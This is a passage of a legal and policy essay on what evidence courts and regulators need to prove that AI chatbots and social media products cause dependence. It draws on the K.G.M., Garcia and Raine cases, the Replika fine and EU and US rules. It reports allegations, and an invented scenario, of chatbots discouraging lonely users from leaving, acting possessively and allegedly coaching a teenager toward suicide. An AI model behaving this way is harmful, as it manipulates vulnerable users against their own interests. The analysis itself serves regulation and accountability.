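The jury answered yes to every question about both companies, and none of the questions was about intent. The words "or operation" are useful when no one designed the dependence, because a company that never designed a feature to hook people may still have been careless in how it ran the product.

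The jurors split 10 to 2, and California requires only nine votes in a civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. They also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*.

Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary civil claims. Malice, one basis for awarding them, can include despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of people's safety, even if the company did not want to hurt anyone. The judge later upheld a finding of that kind against Meta, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account by the plaintiff's lawyers. The finding of conscious disregard doubled the award.

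Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents to show that executives knew about and discussed the products' addictive effects on children. They also presented evidence that the companies had deliberately designed their products to hook young users. This evidence limits the verdict's value as a precedent for dependence that no one designed. The jury did not have to find intent, but nobody knows whether it would have reached the same verdict against a company whose records contained only a monthly test.

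The verdict may be overturned on appeal. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial, writing that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta replied that the claim was an attempt to get around the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Google called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Good Morning America. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

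Another Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). These settlements prove nothing about what the products did, because even an innocent company can sensibly settle to avoid an expensive trial with an uncertain result. By June, more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court there.

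### Why a claim can succeed without intent

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm that the failure caused. It does not require proof of the company's motives. A defective-design claim focuses on the product instead of the company's behaviour. In many states, a court asks whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative. Under some versions of this rule, a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

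For the invented company, the alternative might be a version that gives equally useful answers without discouraging lonely users from leaving. If the company could have built that version at little extra cost, a claimant would have a good argument that the warmer one was defective. As under the FTC's unfairness test, the company's defence would be stronger if the only alternative was a version that was less warm to everyone.

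A court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, alleging that he had become addicted to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

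She also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. But she dismissed the claim that depended most on the company's state of mind, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because she did not consider the alleged conduct outrageous.

The ruling also shows how staff warnings can become evidence of what a company knew. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, who had developed an earlier chatbot at Google. Google employees had allegedly raised concerns in 2021 that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway held that these alleged warnings could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway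 could not yet consider whether anyone had fixed the problem after 2021. This objection is serious because a warning that a company acted on is evidence of care.

Character.AI's main defence was free speech. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts have consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman thinks this is clearly wrong and calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected similar claims about the game platform Roblox. The court thought "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying that the game's features were engaging.

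The line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video contains. A chatbot's warmth is in its words, so a claim that its replies were too affectionate comes close to a complaint about expression. As with the youth-safety laws, a challenge to how the company selects versions of the chatbot would be easier to defend against a free-speech objection.

### Allegations, settlements and findings

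No court tested Garcia's evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The families had alleged that the companies "knowingly" exposed minors to an unsafe product, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026), but the settlement left unresolved whether the companies had done so.

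Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company also cited high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Anyone who buys the app will find it hard to claim not to have known about its alleged effects on teenagers.

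The suits against OpenAI concern a general assistant, so they are closer to the invented case. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for their son. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing that November, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and had had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that figure is right, it is relevant to whether OpenAI took care, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's other replies made things worse.

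Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October 2026. All three accuse OpenAI of negligence, and one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any chatbot case so far.

| Case | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 | What it has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M.'s case against Meta and YouTube | Negligence, failure to warn | $6 million verdict, under appeal | A finding of negligence and malice |
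| Second Los Angeles trial | Addictive design | Settled during jury selection | Nothing about fault |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective product, negligence, deceptive practices | Settled in principle in January 2026 | Only that most claims could proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related suits | Mainly negligence and defective design | No reported verdict | Nothing yet, because OpenAI disputes the allegations |

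### One person's illness and a million users

Causation is often the weakest part of an individual's claim. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. OpenAI will probably respond that the illness came first. The "substantial factor" test helps claimants because they do not have to show that a product was the only cause, but they still have to separate its contribution from other causes.

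Statistics that are strong evidence for a regulator may not be enough to prove that a product harmed a particular person. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 lonely users of the invented company's plainer version develop depression within a year, compared with 30 in every 1,000 users of the warmer one. Among 100,000 lonely users of the warmer version, 3,000 would develop depression, including 2,000 who would have done so anyway. The 1,000 extra cases would be powerful evidence for a regulator. But the chance that the update caused any particular person's depression would be one in three, so none of the 3,000 could prove causation on the statistics alone. The rate among users of the warmer version would have to rise above 40 in 1,000 before the update became the more likely explanation.

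Personal evidence can change those odds. For example, a claimant might have slept well until the week of the update, told the chatbot every night that they wanted to stop, and recovered after deleting the app. But someone who is dependent without being ill may have no claim, because courts seldom award negligence damages for lost friendships or weakened judgment.

The company would also argue that users chose to keep using the AI. That defence is stronger against a 35-year-old than against a child. If a California jury blamed the 35-year-old for 40% of the harm, a $100,000 award would fall to $60,000. A user's failed attempts to stop would weaken this argument, as they would in an FTC case.

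A state can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under consumer law. The day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The case was about sexual exploitation, not dependence, but it also relied on internal messages that the state presented as warnings Meta had ignored. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The state did not have to prove what had caused each child's depression to obtain it.

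Individual tragedies are also poor evidence about a whole user base. About 10 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,000 of the invented company's 10 million users would die by suicide each year even if its chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. Lawyers also choose cases with severe injuries and striking transcripts, so people who have quietly stopped seeing their friends rarely appear in court.

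A single case can still reveal what other evidence misses. A transcript covering six months may show a chatbot becoming steadily more possessive, and it may also expose a missing safeguard that affects every user. Once a family sends that transcript to the company, the company knows its product can behave this way and has a reason to find out how often it does.

### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

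Regulators can sometimes act without proving dependence. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks when the authority intervened.

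The authority could establish these failures from documents and the app itself, without interviewing lonely users. But Luka could correct them all and leave its chatbot just as warm. The privacy law may be more useful as a source of evidence. It requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and a company that listed emotional reliance among the risks could not later say that such reliance was unforeseeable.

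### The incentive not to look

A manager who had followed K.G.M.'s case might decide that not investigating is safer. If the invented company's analyst had never broken down the return rate, a lawyer would have no finding from May, email from June or discussion from July to read out in court.

The law removes part of that advantage. A company can be negligent about a risk it didn't know of but should have, and deliberate ignorance sometimes counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants know a fact, for legal purposes, if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that cancelled the analyst's study after reading the 60 complaints might meet that test.

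A company can still benefit from not investigating whether its product causes harm. Half of K.G.M.'s award depended on conscious disregard, which is hard to prove against a company that never looked for harm. Claimants must also show what an investigation would have found, although only the company had the data to carry one out.

Companies still have reasons to investigate. Crowell & Moring advises them to audit their products for features that plaintiffs might call addictive, and to record the safety considerations behind their design decisions. US courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, so the company could make its chatbot plainer in August without admitting that the January update was careless. That protection often does not cover the study that led to the repair, so the company would be in the worst position if it did the study and ignored the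 result. A competitor that never did a study might escape punitive damages for the same harm, an advantage that only a legal duty to monitor would remove.

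## What proof a regulator would need

If a company never studied its users, the regulator has no damaging study to quote and must build its case from other evidence. Transcripts, trials, usage data and emails prove different things, and none covers every element in the laws.

| Legal element | Evidence that can prove it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Transcripts, repeated tests of the chatbot, recordings of its interface | Rules on "designed" or "intended" features also need records of what people at the company chose |
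| Vulnerability | Age checks, medical records, usage data for separate groups | Loneliness is not on the AI Act's list, and vulnerability that develops during use needs measuring at two points in time |
| Distortion | Trials that vary the suspect behaviour, users' failed attempts to stop or cancel | Trials show that behaviour changed, but seldom that people were less able to decide |
| Causation | Random assignment to two versions that differ only in the suspect behaviour | Trials last weeks, include few vulnerable people and describe groups, not individuals |
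| Harm | Medical and sleep records, follow-up surveys, testimony | Dependence questionnaires have no agreed cut-off, and few studies follow people for years |
| Foreseeability | Published research, complaints, staff warnings, competitors' safety tests | A company that never looked has few records of its own |

New York's attorney general will need only the proof in the table's first row and proof that the user counted as a minor, while an authority that accuses a company of manipulation under the AI Act needs the proof in nearly every row.

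### The hardest elements

Distortion is hard to prove because the AI Act sets no threshold for it. Teo and colleagues point out that influencing someone's thoughts differs from distorting their behaviour, and that researchers have demonstrated the influence on thoughts more clearly. If a user comes to believe that their friends don't understand them, their thoughts have changed. If they also stop answering those friends' calls, their behaviour has changed too, but the authority must still show that the chatbot left them less able to decide. BEUC similarly found that, for companion apps, uncertainty about which practices the ban covers limits its use.

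Teo and colleagues also doubt that a ban which applies from the day of release can depend on individual experiences. Some users credit chatbots with improving their mental health, while some families blame them for deaths. A company does need to know in advance what it may release, but a rule can depend on how often an outcome occurs in a group, which the company can measure before most users receive the product.

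Their objection about time is harder to answer. Courts are used to harms that can be traced to an identifiable moment, such as a crash or a false statement, whereas dependence builds up over months and no single reply causes it. A trial partly solves this problem because it compares people at the end of the period, without having to trace the harm to particular conversations. But it can't detect dependence that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts.

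### Actual effects, likely effects and missing checks

To prove an actual effect, an authority has to find people the product changed and establish what happened to them. Such proof is the strongest basis for a large fine or compensation, but it is also the slowest to obtain, because the harm must happen first.

A likelihood rule lets the authority use evidence about people other than the company's users. It might present a trial of similar replies and explain why the company's users would react in the same way. The dispute is then about how closely the trial resembles the company's case. The company will say that the trial used a different model, older participants or an unusually cold version for comparison.

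Proving a breach of a duty to assess and reduce risks requires different evidence. The authority reads the company's risk assessment, if one exists, and checks it against what the company knew. The European Commission takes this approach in its case against TikTok and in its preliminary finding of April 2026 against Meta. Galissaire describes the Meta finding as one of failure to adequately assess and mitigate the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. The Commission does not have to identify, in either case, a particular child who was hurt.

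The weakness of this approach is that the quality of an assessment does not establish whether the product is harmful. The usual remedy is also modest, since the company may only have to do the assessment properly. Still, a proper assessment may produce the trial that the authority lacked, and a company that ignores its result is in a much worse position.

### What a difference between 4% and 6% proves

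In an invented example, the company with 10 million users randomly assigns some of them to its live version and others to a neutral version that differs only in its warmth. Some months later, 4% of the neutral group and 6% of the live group score above a questionnaire's threshold for dependence.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 6% ÷ 4% | 1.5 |
| Attributable share among affected users | (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 | One third |
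| Extra cases among all users | (6% − 4%) × 10 million | 200,000 |
| People needed in each group | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² | About 1,860 |

The relative risk is the rate of dependence with the warm design divided by the rate without it. The attributable share is the fraction of dependent users whose dependence is due to the design. Of every six dependent users of the live version, four would have become dependent anyway.

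The last row gives the size of trial needed to detect the difference reliably. The 1.96 sets two-sided significance at 5%, so if the versions were equally risky, chance would produce a significant difference, in either direction, only one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

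#### One user's claim

A user who sued with only these figures would probably lose, for the same reason as the users with depression in the earlier example. The design would be the more likely cause only if more than 8% of the live group were dependent.

The chance that the design played a part may be higher than one-third, because the trial measures only the net change. The warm version might have made 300,000 people dependent while keeping 100,000 others from becoming so, perhaps by helping them through a bad month. The net increase would still be 200,000, but the design would have caused half of the 600,000 cases. A trial cannot distinguish this from the possibility that the design caused 200,000 cases and prevented none. Personal evidence, such as a diary or a medical record, therefore matters more to an individual than a larger trial.

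#### Ten million users

A regulator can ask for an order to change the product without knowing which 200,000 people the design affected, because the order would protect all of them. The estimate is uncertain, but even its low end is large. With 1,860 people in each group, the likely range (the 95% confidence interval) is about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, or 60,000 to 340,000 people.

Whether the same result shows that dependence is "likely" depends on whether the law looks at each user or at users as a group. A design that raises the share of users who become dependent by two percentage points is unlikely to make any particular user dependent, but it is almost certain to make some of 10 million users dependent. The proposed KIDS Act refers to behaviour "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the plural favours looking at users as a group. The AI Act covers harm that is reasonably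 likely to befall a person or a group of persons, so an authority could make the same argument under it. If courts instead assessed each user separately, a product could harm hundreds of thousands of people without meeting the "likely" test.

#### When the effect is concentrated

The invented update described earlier affected only the 1% of users who were lonely or anxious. Suppose it raised dependence among them from 20% to 45% and did nothing to anyone else. The overall rate would rise from 4% to 4.25%, and a trial that recruited from all users would need about 99,000 people in each group to detect that increase. A trial that recruited only lonely and anxious people would need just over 50 in each.

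The smaller trial would also help individuals. The relative risk in this group is 2.25, so the attributable share is 56%, and a lonely user could show that the update was more likely than not the cause. The regulator would have to choose the group before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one that did badly by chance.

### When a score counts as dependence

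All these figures depend on where the researchers set the threshold and how accurate the questionnaire is. Suppose it identifies every dependent user but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. If the true rates were 1% and 3%, the trial would report roughly 4% and 6%. The number of extra cases would hardly change, but the relative risk would appear to be 1.5 when it was really 3, and the design would account for two-thirds of the real cases. A poor questionnaire can therefore defeat an individual's claim while barely weakening the regulator's case.

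A court would also want to know what the score means in someone's daily life. Without a diagnosis, an authority could still prove that a person had tried and failed to cut down and that AI use had displaced other activities. It could require both problems to persist for, say, two months, so that a bad fortnight would not count. This standard would miss people who have never tried to stop and might not know whether they could. An experiment could find out by asking them to stop using the AI for a week.

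A regulator could also define the threshold by the chatbot's behaviour. Roeingh says the grey area starts where regular use turns into reliance, and gives the examples of a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. A regulator can look for all three in transcripts. But a child may come to consult only the chatbot even if it does none of these things, so these signs work better as reasons to investigate than as a definition.

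The threshold should also depend on how it will be used. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which users to offer help, since an unnecessary message does little damage, but a finding that could lead to a fine needs a higher one.

### What regulators can demand to see

The company holds most of the evidence in the table, and regulators' powers to obtain it vary widely.

Under the AI Act, authorities can use the EU's general powers for checking products to demand documents, technical information and data, inspect premises, and obtain a product for testing. The Act adds access to training and testing data, and in some circumstances to source code, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk, which a general chatbot normally is not. The AI Office can also request technical documentation from companies that develop general-purpose models and evaluate those models directly, including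 through their source code. Those evaluations are mainly for enforcing the Act's rules on models, so a company might dispute their use in a case about manipulation.

The Digital Services Act goes further for the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission can require them to explain how they design and test their algorithms, order access to databases, interview staff and make a company preserve documents. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a false answer. Researchers can also apply for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. A national authority vets them, and the company can ask for changes to a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers could use this route to compare late-night use before and after an update, but not at the invented company, because it does not run a designated service.

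In the United States, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order companies to file reports for a general study, as it did with seven chatbot companies in 2025. State attorneys general have similar powers. People who sue can obtain emails and test results through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but usually only if their claim survives an early attempt to dismiss it. A settlement may then keep that evidence from the public. Researchers appear to have no general federal right to companies' data.

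Coordination also matters, as Galissaire notes, because the same feature may fall under the proposed KIDS Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and consumer law, and different authorities may enforce them. The proposal calls for these authorities to cooperate. For example, a consumer authority with a good case about cancelled subscriptions might lack the model tests that the AI Office holds.

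Access alone will not supply all the evidence listed in the table. Logs can show that someone opened the app 40 times a night, but not that they had promised themselves to stop. If nobody has run a trial, none of these powers clearly lets an authority order one just to complete its evidence. It would usually need the company's agreement or a finding that the company had broken a duty to assess risks.

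### Making the company prove its case

Many campaigners therefore want companies to supply the proof. The DSA Observatory argues that unfair practices may be hidden from consumers in the architecture of a digital service. EDRi wants traders to prove that their services are fair by design and by default. A child-safety report for the European Commission also recommended shifting the burden of proof to digital services, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

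Milder versions shift the burden of proof only when something triggers it. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require businesses to prove compliance once consumers signal potential misconduct. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* would shift the burden once manipulation is plausible. At the invented company, 60 complaints might count as a signal but would not by themselves make manipulation plausible. EU consumer law already provides a narrow precedent by allowing a court or authority to require a trader to substantiate a factual claim.

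DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the technology industry's association, replied that reversing the burden would encourage "defensive over-compliance". A company that feared having to prove a negative might remove all warmth, including replies that help people. The objection has force because proving a negative requires many participants. Suppose the company had to show that its live version raises dependence by no more than one percentage point. If the true rate were 4% in both versions, it would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. A company with 10 million users could run that test, but one with 5,000 could not. Even a successful test would not rule out as many as 100,000 extra cases among 10 million users.

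A better rule would shift the burden of proof only for facts that the company alone can establish. The authority would have to show that a behaviour exists and that research links it to dependence. The company would then have to explain how it selected the behaviour, what it measured and why it rejected safer versions. If it had kept no records, the authority could ask the court to resolve those points against the company. EDRi's proposal for design logs and documentation of experiments would support such a rule, and it would cost little because companies already record test results to choose between versions.

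Public debate often confuses a duty to assess risk with a reversed burden of proof. Euractiv describes the KIDS Act proposal as making technology giants prove that their services are safe by design. A duty to assess risk requires a company to produce a document, whereas under a reversed burden of proof the company would lose the case if the evidence about actual risk were evenly balanced.

### Presumptions, paired tests and monitoring

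#### Presumptions from listed features

Legislators can avoid much of the argument about evidence by naming suspect features. The proposed Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint of Vermont introduced in the US House in July 2026, would bar chatbot companies from giving minors features such as avatars and typing bubbles, the dots that suggest someone is composing a reply. An investigator could use one screenshot to prove that a chatbot has a typing bubble. Companies would face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected minor, according to the news agency IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026), or up to $5 million for 1,000 teenagers. Counting by minor also avoids New York's uncertainty about whether each reply is a separate violation.

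Designers add typing bubbles, and removing them would leave a model's learned warmth untouched. EDRi's grey list, a set of borderline tactics that the law would presume unfair unless the company proved otherwise, is more flexible than a ban. It would suit replies that discourage users from leaving, for example. A company could keep a reply that checks on a distressed user if it could show that the reply did not keep other users from leaving. The drawback is that a company would not know whether its evidence was good enough until someone challenged it.

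#### Paired tests before release

A law could require companies to compare each new version with a plainer one and measure dependence as well as return visits. This would directly test whether the new version causes dependence. However, a three-month trial is too slow for a product that changes every month, since the company would have replaced the tested version before the results arrived.

The company could instead test how it selects versions. It might keep 1% of consenting users on versions chosen without regard to return visits and compare them with similar users of the ordinary product. In the invented company, that would be 100,000 people, just enough to detect the concentrated effect described above if all of them answered the questionnaire. Some would miss improvements that everyone else received. Regulators would also have to approve the neutral version, because a company could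 otherwise choose one so irritating that people became preoccupied with making it work.

#### Monitoring after release

The KIDS Act proposal would require continued monitoring, which can reveal an increase in late-night use or failed cancellations long after a trial would have ended. But without a comparison group, the company won't know whether its update or the school holidays caused the increase.

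Monitoring also means examining private lives. The Digital Fairness Act proposal's rules on personalised advertising and prices don't oblige traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. That protects privacy, but a general duty to look for dependence would weaken that protection. A short voluntary survey of a random sample would intrude less than a classifier that reads every conversation, although the most dependent users might not answer it.

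#### Safe harbours for companies that look

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. Here, it could spare a company fines or punitive damages for problems the company found through its own study, provided it reported them and acted promptly. Regulators could still order changes, and injured users could still claim compensation. This would reduce the advantage a company now gains by not investigating.

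Companies could run studies too weak to find anything. With only 200 people in each group, the company in the example would have about a 15% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 6%. It could then present the lack of a significant difference as proof of care. A safe harbour should specify the outcomes, the vulnerable groups and the minimum study size, and require the company to register its plan in advance. Small companies could pool their studies or pay into a shared one.

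### The case against acting on weak evidence

ITIF argues that lawmakers reflexively legislate to protect children from each new technology, and that they should resist moral panic and address documented harms. It counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that differing state rules could complicate compliance without protecting children. Its warning about old remedies is fair, because a rule borrowed from social media, such as a limit on endless feeds, would not affect a chatbot's replies.

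Mistaken regulation can also harm people. Teo and colleagues observe that human-like qualities make a companion both useful and risky, and that the benefits and harms presumably both grow as it becomes more human-like. A rule that makes a chatbot less warm may therefore reduce the comfort it gives to people who were never at risk. The researchers conclude that the field still lacks a theory of harm, an account of what is harmful about companion AI, for whom and in which circumstances. Without one, a regulator might remove the wrong feature and leave the cause of the harm in place.

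Chance will also produce some false alarms. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, a harmless feature has a 2.5% probability of appearing harmful. A regulator that tested 40 harmless features would wrongly find one harmful on average, and companies would be right to demand a second trial before redesigning a product.

Waiting for conclusive evidence can also do harm. If the difference between 4% and 6% is real, 200,000 more people are dependent, and a regulator that acts only on documented harm will always act too late for the first of them. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans stress the precautionary principle, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. That principle allows authorities to act on a serious risk before the science is settled, so it helps to justify temporary protection. But under the Act, an authority must still prove every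 element of a violation before it can impose a fine.

The strength of the evidence should therefore limit the remedy. Complaints and a suspicious pattern in usage data are enough to justify demanding records. If the law allows it, a plausible mechanism and one small trial could support an order to test further and offer a plainer version in the meantime, because the company can reverse both if the suspicion proves wrong. Before ordering the company to withdraw the warm version from everyone, a regulator should have a repeated result and examine who would be worse off without it. In the invented trial, about 112 people on the live version scored above the threshold, compared with 74 on the neutral one. That difference of 38 people is a good reason to run a second trial, but it is weak support for a €140 million fine.
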